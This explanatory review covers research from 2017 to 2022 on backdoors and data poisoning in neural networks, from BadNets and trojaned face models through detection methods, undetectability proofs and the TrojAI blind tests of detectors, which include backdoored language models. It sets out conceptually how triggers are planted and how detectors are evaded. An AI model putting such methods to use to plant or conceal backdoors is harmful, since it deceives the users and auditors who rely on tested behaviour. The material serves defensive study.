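# Backdoor and data-poisoning research in deep learning, 2017 to 2022

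## What a backdoor is and how the first ones were planted

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, or trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text. Without it, the network behaves much like an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors in deep networks began to grow quickly in 2017, when many users had begun to pay cloud companies to train their networks or to download finished models.

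Most of the early experiments used classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A classifier's answers depend on its weights, often millions of numbers, and training adjusts these step by step until the answers fit a large set of labelled examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually chooses a target label, the wrong answer that the trigger should produce. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

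Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Poisoning is older than backdoors, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006. The early attacks aimed to make a model useless, for example by making a spam filter block legitimate mail. Standard accuracy measures usually expose that kind of damage, but a backdoor may barely change them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared both kinds of attack on small image datasets. Wrong labels alone visibly lowered ordinary accuracy, whereas backdoor poisoning lowered it by at most 3.3 percentage points and succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of images containing the trigger.

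Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that cause a model to err even though no one has tampered with it. An attacker who uses adversarial examples has to find a weakness the model already has. A backdoor attacker changes the model first, and so has much more freedom to choose the signal that triggers the error.

### An attacker who controls training

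Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who hands the training of a network to an outside company. The user specifies the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) and gets back a set of weights, Θ′. Before accepting them, the user measures the network's accuracy on labelled examples that the company has never seen, and requires

A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*,

where F_Θ′ is the network with the returned weights, D_valid the held-back examples, A the accuracy and a* the user's minimum. A malicious trainer has to meet this condition and also make the network give different answers from an honest one when the trigger is present. The two aims hardly conflict, because the user's examples contain no triggers.

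The architecture is the harder constraint. A trainer could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the weights of the ordinary network could handle both the normal task and the trigger.

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the mixture. In one version, the network was meant to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. On clean images, the backdoored network had an average error of 0.48%, if anything slightly better than the 0.50% of a network trained without the poisoned copies. On triggered images, it failed to give the attacker's label only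 0.56% of the time on average. Some filters in its first layer, the small pattern detectors that scan the image, appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. The poisoned share of the training set was large, though, and the smallest they reported was 10%.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Three networks, each backdoored with one of these triggers, classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs bearing their trigger as speed limits. Their average accuracy on images without a trigger was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

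Those averages hide a drop in one class. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have questioned. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but not how reliably.

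### An attacker who can only add data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker than one who controls the whole of training. This attacker can add a few labelled images to the training set, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might, but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. In the paper's example, a face recognition system controls a door, and the attacker wants it to identify him as an employee who has access. The researchers used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only when the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

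The smallest attack used five images. The researchers made five copies of one photograph of a face, added slight random noise to each (at most 5 steps on the 256-step brightness scale) and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The backdoor covers that photograph and near-duplicates of it, but the test does not establish that it would work on a new picture of the same person.

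For a backdoor that anyone can use, the attacker needs a pattern that can go onto any face. One method blends the pattern into the whole image:

Π_α(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here x is an ordinary image, k is the pattern and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 255 becomes 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131. The attacker can choose a low α for the training images, which a person might inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. When 115 training images carried a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2, the attack succeeded on 97.43% of test images carrying it at α = 0.5.

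A person in front of a camera can't blend noise into the whole picture, so Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto faces. With medium-sized glasses, 57 added images gave a success rate of around 90%. The figure of "around 50" images often cited from the paper comes from this result. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the added images.

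The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of glasses. In a stealthier variant, the researchers made the glasses faint in the training images and fully visible at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time for medium or large purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed glasses. It took 577 images to bring every pattern above 90%. Physical glasses worn by people were less reliable still. Five volunteers posed from several angles, and the poisoned data for each test included real photographs of the other four. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate with two of the volunteers, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

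The attacker's 57 images are only about 0.01% of the whole dataset, but they all have the same label. An average label has 600,000 / 1,283 ≈ 468 images, so the added 57 would be 57 of 525, or about 11% of the examples for that person. The training procedure also drew 90 images per label in each round, however many the label had, so roughly ten of the 90 for an average label would show the trigger. The 0.01% is a fair measure of how little an attacker has to add to a large collection, but 11% is a better guide to how much influence the attacker needs over what the model learns about the target person.

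A defender could count the images per label, but these counts already varied widely before any poisoning. Chen and colleagues also tried discarding the 5% of training images furthest from the average image. They tested this filter on two attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned images in either.

### An attacker with a finished model and no data

Companies and universities often publish a trained model but keep the training data private. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with only the published model. The paper appeared as a Purdue University technical report in 2017 and at the NDSS security conference in 2018. The attacker downloads the model, alters it and republishes it, perhaps as an improved version. The attack has three steps.

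First, the attacker computes the trigger. He chooses its shape and position, for instance a small square or a logo, and picks one or a few neurons in a middle layer. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the layer before it, and the method favours one with large incoming weights, since changes in the image move it easily. A search then adjusts the pixels inside the shape so as to reduce

cost = Σ (tᵢ − fᵢ(x))²,

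where fᵢ(x) is the current value of neuron i for image x and tᵢ is a high value that the attacker wants it to reach. Pixels outside the shape stay fixed. In a face recognition model the search raised one well-chosen neuron from 0 to 107. A randomly picked neuron stayed at 0, and the backdoor built on it worked on only 47.4% of triggered images of people the model already knew, against 91.6% for the well-chosen one.

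Next, the attacker generates substitute training data. For the face model, the attacker starts with an average of many faces from an unrelated public collection and changes its pixels until the model identifies the image as a given person with high confidence. The attacker repeats this for every label. The resulting images mostly look nothing like the people, but they serve the same purpose in training as the original data.

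In the last step, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neurons and the output, using two copies of each stand-in image. One is plain and keeps its own label, and the other is stamped with the trigger and given the target label. The stamped copies strengthen the path from the chosen neurons to the target label, while the plain ones are meant to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

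Liu and colleagues applied the method to five models, one each for recognizing faces, recognizing speech, estimating a person's age from a photograph, classifying sentences by attitude, and steering in a driving simulator. The backdoors added an average of 2.35% to the test error on the original data. The trigger worked on 88.6% to 100% of inputs in the four classifiers. In the simulator, the trigger was a roadside billboard. The car drove normally without it but turned right, off the track, when it appeared. Liu and colleagues say the whole attack takes less than a day, but they also report that building the stand-in data for the largest model took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, on a laptop. That is still short compared with the weeks that training a large network could take.

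The researchers needed stand-in data because their first method, incremental learning, had failed. This form of fine-tuning makes small weight changes to preserve what a model already does. They trained the face model on new faces stamped with a trigger. It then gave the attacker's label to 99% of stamped images from the new collection, but to only 36% of stamped images of the people it had originally learned. For those people, the old associations outweighed the new one, so an attacker without the original data cannot rely on simply adding an association to override existing ones.

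### Whether a backdoor survives retraining

Users who download a model often fine-tune it for their own task, and a backdoor is much less of a threat if fine-tuning removes it. Gu and colleagues tested this with their traffic sign network. In their scenario, a user who wants to recognise Swedish signs keeps the convolutional layers, the early part of the network that extracts shapes from the image, and retrains the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish data. Because the Swedish signs have different labels, the attacker no longer aims for one chosen answer, only for more mistakes.

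The retrained network did make more mistakes on triggered images, where its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean original. On clean images it scored 74.9%, slightly better than the clean network's 72.7%, so the user would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. The effect of 8.6 percentage points was much weaker than the near-total control in the earlier tests.

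The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop, 25%, which depends on an extra step. Before publishing the model, the attacker finds the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplies their input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, which made the amplified attack easier to notice.

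Liu and colleagues found something similar when they converted their age model to recognise gender by retraining its last two layers. Accuracy on triggered faces was 56.0%, compared with 74.8% for a clean model converted the same way.

A third experiment from the period, reported in *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), had a very different result. Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained a small digit classifier to give a chosen answer whenever it received a printed "4" instead of a handwritten digit. The backdoor worked 99.2% of the time. They then continued training on 12,000 clean handwritten digits, a fifth of the original amount. The backdoor's success rate dropped to 5.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

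The results probably differ because different parts of the networks were retrained. In the traffic sign network, the neurons that responded to the trigger were in a layer that the user did not retrain, and they still fired after the conversion to Swedish signs. The digit classifier had a single hidden layer, and the defenders continued training the network on its original task. Both were small image models, and later experiments examined the same question in language models. Judging from the early work, retraining the last layers weakens a backdoor without removing it, while retraining more of the network can nearly eliminate a simple one.

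### Opportunity and actual use

The attacks on published models depend on getting a user to download the wrong file. Gu and colleagues examined how easy that would be on the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular site for sharing trained networks. Twenty-two of the entries it linked to listed no cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that lets a user check that a file is the one its author published. For one well-known model, the listed hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected a forgotten update, not an attack. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues also reported a bug in Keras, a widely used programming library, that made its download function skip the hash check. When they replaced a correct hash with zeros, the model still loaded.

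The researchers did not report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses, and they had planted every backdoor in these experiments themselves. The results are good evidence that a backdoored model can pass the accuracy test most users would rely on, but they include no estimate of how many models in circulation have backdoors. Attempts to fool models that nobody has tampered with are better documented. NIST cites the identity-checking company ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks.

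## Methods for finding a backdoor, and a proof of their limits

A backdoored model can pass an accuracy test, so ruling out a backdoor requires other checks, which depend on what the user has. A company that trains its own network on outside data can inspect the training examples, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights and some test images. Within two years of the first attacks, researchers had proposed spectral signatures for checking training data and Neural Cleanse for checking finished models.

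### Filtering the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume that an attacker adds mislabelled images with a trigger to the user's training data, as in BadNets. A trigger can be a single pixel, and when they applied their test to the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect. They therefore applied it to the learned representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each image before the final layer picks a label. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the trigger predicts the target label very well, so the poisoned images should stand apart in the representation from clean images with the same label.

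The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. For one label, compute the representation R(x) of every image x, and subtract the average for that label.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the result, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − mean)·v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
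5. Remove the images with the highest scores. If the defender believes that at most a share ε of the images is poisoned, remove a share of 1.5ε to leave a margin.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then retrain from scratch on the remaining images.

The direction v tends to point towards the poisoned examples because a small group far from the rest adds a lot of variation along the line between them. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added mislabelled cars to the cat images. The top singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

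They also proved when the filter has to work. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. A cut-off along v separates the groups, with an error rate below ε in each, if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With σ² = 1, the squared distance must be at least 6/0.05 = 120 when 5% of the images are poisoned, and 6/0.10 = 60 when 10% are. The guarantee therefore requires poisoned images to lie further from the clean ones when they make up a smaller share of the data. The proof does not show that a real network will separate the two groups this far, so the support for using the method comes from experiments.

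Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In a run with the target label "cat" and 10% poison, the filter removed every poisoned image, and retraining cut the attack success rate from 92.0% to 0.0%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 92.39% to 92.44%. In a run with the target label "bird" and 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57 of them, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained only on clean data made the same error on 1.2% of the images.

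More natural variety within a label could hide the poison. To test this, the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets". The filter still left at most six poisoned images.

In practice, a defender has to guess ε and choose which layer to examine. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied how much such choices matter for models that process computer code. The usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of their attack scenarios, and no single configuration worked best against every attack. In one scenario with a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better settings.

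### Poison with correct labels

A person who looks through the training data can also catch wrong labels, such as a car labelled as a cat. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided wrong labels in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks in which every poisoned example has the label a careful person would give it, and they credit Koh and Liang (2017) with a similar earlier attack. Their method uses no trigger and is meant to make the network misclassify one chosen test image.

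The attacker starts with the chosen image t and an ordinary image b from the class whose label t should receive. The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f is the representation just before the final layer and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps p looking like b, so a person gives it b's label. The first moves its representation close to that of t. When the network learns to label p correctly, it tends to give t the same label.

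Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. They point out that this was an easy case because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801). When they retrained all the layers of another network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

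Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into a backdoor with a reusable trigger. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target category, since no pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, but its representation is close to that of an image from another category with the trigger pasted on. The trigger never appears in the training data.

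The experiments used ten pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones in the target category. The poisoned classifiers averaged 98.2% accuracy on clean images but only 43.7% on images carrying the trigger. Poisoning with mislabelled images that visibly contained the trigger reduced the latter accuracy about as much, to 42.4%.

Saha and colleagues then ran the spectral signatures filter on their own poisoned data and gave it the category to search. It removed 135 of the 900 images each time. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the other two the filter found 8 and 55 of the 100 poisoned images. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The researchers attribute this to the clean and poisoned images in the target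 category not being far enough apart.

This may be partly because they retrained only the last layer, so the poison could not change the representation. Tran and colleagues' argument relies on training to strengthen the trigger's signal there. The result is therefore strong evidence against using the filter when fine-tuning only the last layer of a pretrained network, but weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

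### Searching a finished model for its trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that the defender has only the finished network and some correctly labelled images. They search for an input change that would act as a trigger, an approach called trigger inversion. Making a clean network classify every image as a stop sign normally takes a large change to the images, but a small patch may be enough if an attacker has planted a backdoor with that target label.

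For each label y, the method searches for the smallest patch that sends images of all other labels to y. It changes an image x to (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. The search minimises

ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over the available clean images. Here f(·) is the network's prediction and ℓ measures how far it is from y. The size of the patch, |m|, is the sum of the mask values. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

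This gives one patch size per label, and the defender then checks whether any of them is unusually small:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

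In an invented example, a model has ten labels with patch sizes of 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5. The smallest patch has an index of 62.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) ≈ 3.4, so the defender flags its label. The next smallest, at 60, has an index of only 1.2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four using the BadNets method, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognition models from Liu and colleagues, with triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method was less precise about which labels the attacker had targeted. In a face model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. If the patch sizes followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 2 would flag about 29 of the 1,283 labels by chance. Checking this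 model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that examined only the most suspicious labels in full.

In the BadNets models, the recovered patch was in the same place as the real trigger and looked similar. In Liu and colleagues' two models, it appeared elsewhere and was smaller than the original, by roughly six times in one and eleven times in the other. The search had found a different way to set off the backdoor, which was enough to detect it.

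The recovered patch can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for the small PubFig dataset), pasted the patch onto a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. They trained each model on this set for one pass. For comparison, they did the same with clean images only. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger.

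| Model | Before | After training with the recovered patch | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, Liu and colleagues' square trigger | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, Liu and colleagues' watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

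Training with the patch lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The last column shows that a short round of fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened the four BadNets backdoors, although Liu, Xie and Srivastava had nearly eliminated a backdoor in a digit classifier by continuing its training on clean digits. Fine-tuning worked much better on Liu and colleagues' models, in which the attack had altered a few specific neurons.

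Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and on most labels having no backdoor. In the traffic sign model, its anomaly index fell below the detection cut-off when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for the digit model and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels.

The outlier test can also fail when one model has several backdoors, because small patches are then no longer unusual. If four more labels in the invented example had backdoors, so that the sizes were 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110, the index of the smallest patch would drop from 3.4 to 0.7. In the traffic sign model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The search still recovered the triggers, though, so a cautious defender could train against the patches for every label without deciding which were suspicious. When Wang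 and colleagues did this on a traffic sign model with a backdoor for every label, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

The attack in *Checkerboard* (2026) exploits the preference for small patches more directly, by making a faint change across the entire image. The poisoned models had an index of 0.96 on one dataset and 1.12 on another, so Neural Cleanse flagged neither. Trigger inversion in general held up better. Later tools gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds of a US government test programme, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

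### What the undetectability proof covers

Attackers had found ways around both defences, but better defences might have followed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether some backdoors could escape every practical test, including tests not yet invented.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a classifier with two possible labels. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can make a small change to any input that flips h̃'s answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

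|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible, where A outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter n. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Under black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and observe the answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the test also receives the full description of the model, including its weights.

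The black-box theorem covers any kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and the remaining digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the normal decision. Even someone who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so trigger inversion would fail too.

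A user who inspects the network may still see the component, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Gu and colleagues had avoided this problem in BadNets by keeping the architecture unchanged.

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights gᵢ into that layer are random numbers that training never changes, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

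h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The attacker runs the specified training algorithm on the specified data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each term, and therefore of the sum, so the label flips. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of neuron. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden sparse direction in random-looking data (sparse PCA).

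This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because its key is the same for every input. Anyone who learns the key from one altered input can use it on all the others.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find. This is narrower than their conclusion that under those assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems do not imply that poisoning training data produces such a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider that unlikely, citing the spectral signatures results. The white-box proofs also require the network's hidden weights to stay random, whereas ordinary deep learning trains them. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the weights of a pre-trained network follow no known distribution with which to compare a suspicious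 model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The guarantee describes what happens as n grows, so it does not establish how large a particular network must be before detection becomes impractical.

Later work covers a wider range of models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the honest trainer also scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as still far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

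The theorems limit detection, but a user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, in which the user adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change has little effect. However, the user must know roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

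## Blind tests of detectors in the TrojAI program

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and they can adjust its settings after seeing the results. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained most of the backdoored models on which they tested Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method. A detector that does well under such conditions may depend on details of those attacks. In a blind test, someone else builds the models and keeps secret which ones have backdoors, so the detector's developers cannot fit their method to the answers.

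IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up blind tests of backdoor detectors in its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program, or TrojAI. It announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 23, 2026), gives the results. The program concentrated on checking finished models rather than training data. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which an attacker could train to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

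### How a round worked

NIST led the testing, and contracted research teams built the detectors. In the first round, in June 2020, the evaluators published 1,000 image classifiers for the teams to learn from and withheld 100 test models and 100 "holdout" models. Over the program, the evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned.

In the early rounds, the classifiers identified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the typical trigger was a coloured polygon. The evaluators then made some triggers work only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, they also trained it on correctly labelled images with the polygon on other signs. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter, and so defeated detectors that searched for a small patch.

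A round proceeded as follows:

1. A team developed a detector on the published models.
2. It packed the detector and all the software it needed into a single file and uploaded it.
3. NIST's server ran the file on the test models, with no network connection.
4. For each model, the detector returned a probability that the model was trojaned.
5. The server compared these probabilities with the truth and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

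Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden test models. The holdout models were meant to reveal this. NIST also withheld the test models from the teams, because a researcher with access to them could have solved some cases by hand.

The first official score was cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−ln(p),

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes are very costly. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned adds 2.3 to the sum, and giving it 0.999 adds 6.9.

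Teams therefore put much effort into adjusting their probabilities, which did not necessarily make their detectors better at telling clean models from trojaned ones. In the December 2022 round, one team restricted its detector to two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another submission separated the two kinds of model better but had a cross-entropy of 0.244.

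The program later made ROC-AUC its main score. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so rescaling them does not change the score.

### From traffic signs to language models

The table gives ROC-AUC scores from rounds of different kinds. The trigger inversion column shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list for the method. The weight analysis column shows the results of one team, from the research institute ICSI. A dash means the round is missing from that set of results.

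| Round | Task of the models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 | – |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.95 | – |
| August 2022 | Locating objects in images | 0.96 | – |
| December 2022 | Spotting malware in PDF files | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects, with more varied models | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent across a grid | 1.00 | 0.99 |
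| November 2023 | Spotting malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (language models) | 1.00 | – |

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. The ICSI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics, using models known to be clean or trojaned. Checking all the models in the PDF round took about ten minutes. The February 2023 round took 34 hours, because the method extracted many more features from those models.

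The method became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They caution that larger models also yield more features, so a classifier needs more example models to learn from. Weight analysis was easier when all the models in a round were fine-tuned from one public original, because any unusual difference from the original was a clue.

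Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially for the larger models. But it needed far more computing, and teams had to redesign it for each kind of model. An object detector makes many predictions per image, so the search has to cover many combinations of object, location and wrong label. Existing tools such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the limit in the August 2022 round was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a tool from Purdue University, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by running short searches first and continuing only with the most promising predictions.

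Text posed a different problem because a search can change a pixel's brightness in small steps but can't move gradually from one word to another. Purdue's PICCOLO replaced the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search could adjust gradually. It then checked whether the model reacted unusually strongly to any of the likely words. PICCOLO scored around 0.9 on 3,839 models from three text rounds and two other attacks.

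For the language models of April 2024, the Purdue team searched for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Its tool, BAIT, tried each vocabulary item as the start of a response and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty regardless of the prompt. BAIT perfectly separated the clean and trojaned models, but the test included only 12 models. If six were trojaned, a random ordering would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but 12 models cover very little variety.

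They were also easy cases, because the evaluators had trained fixed phrases into the models so strongly that, given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model would supply the other two. In a follow-up, they ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 leftover models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was close to guessing. Unreliable triggers hurt detection less in a similar test on question-answering models, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

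The evaluators later trained language models to change the meaning of an answer instead of producing a fixed sentence. One model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often with an advertisement invented to suit the topic. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than the result of answering 0.5 every time. The perfect score of April 2024 is therefore weak evidence that detectors can find backdoors in language models generally.

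### Overfitting and poor transfer

In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions by a team from Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, a weakness that a team testing its own detector could easily have missed. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. In the submissions that the evaluators examined, scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions had apparently not allowed the teams to tune their detectors to the test set.

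A detector that did well on hidden models from one round did not necessarily work on those from another. The evaluators swapped detectors and models among three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021). One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds, although all the models were image classifiers. The Purdue and Rutgers detectors transferred better over time. Teams had to do substantial new work to move between fields, such as images and text.

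Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and number of passes through the data, also affected accuracy. NIST warns in the leaderboard's documentation that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality.

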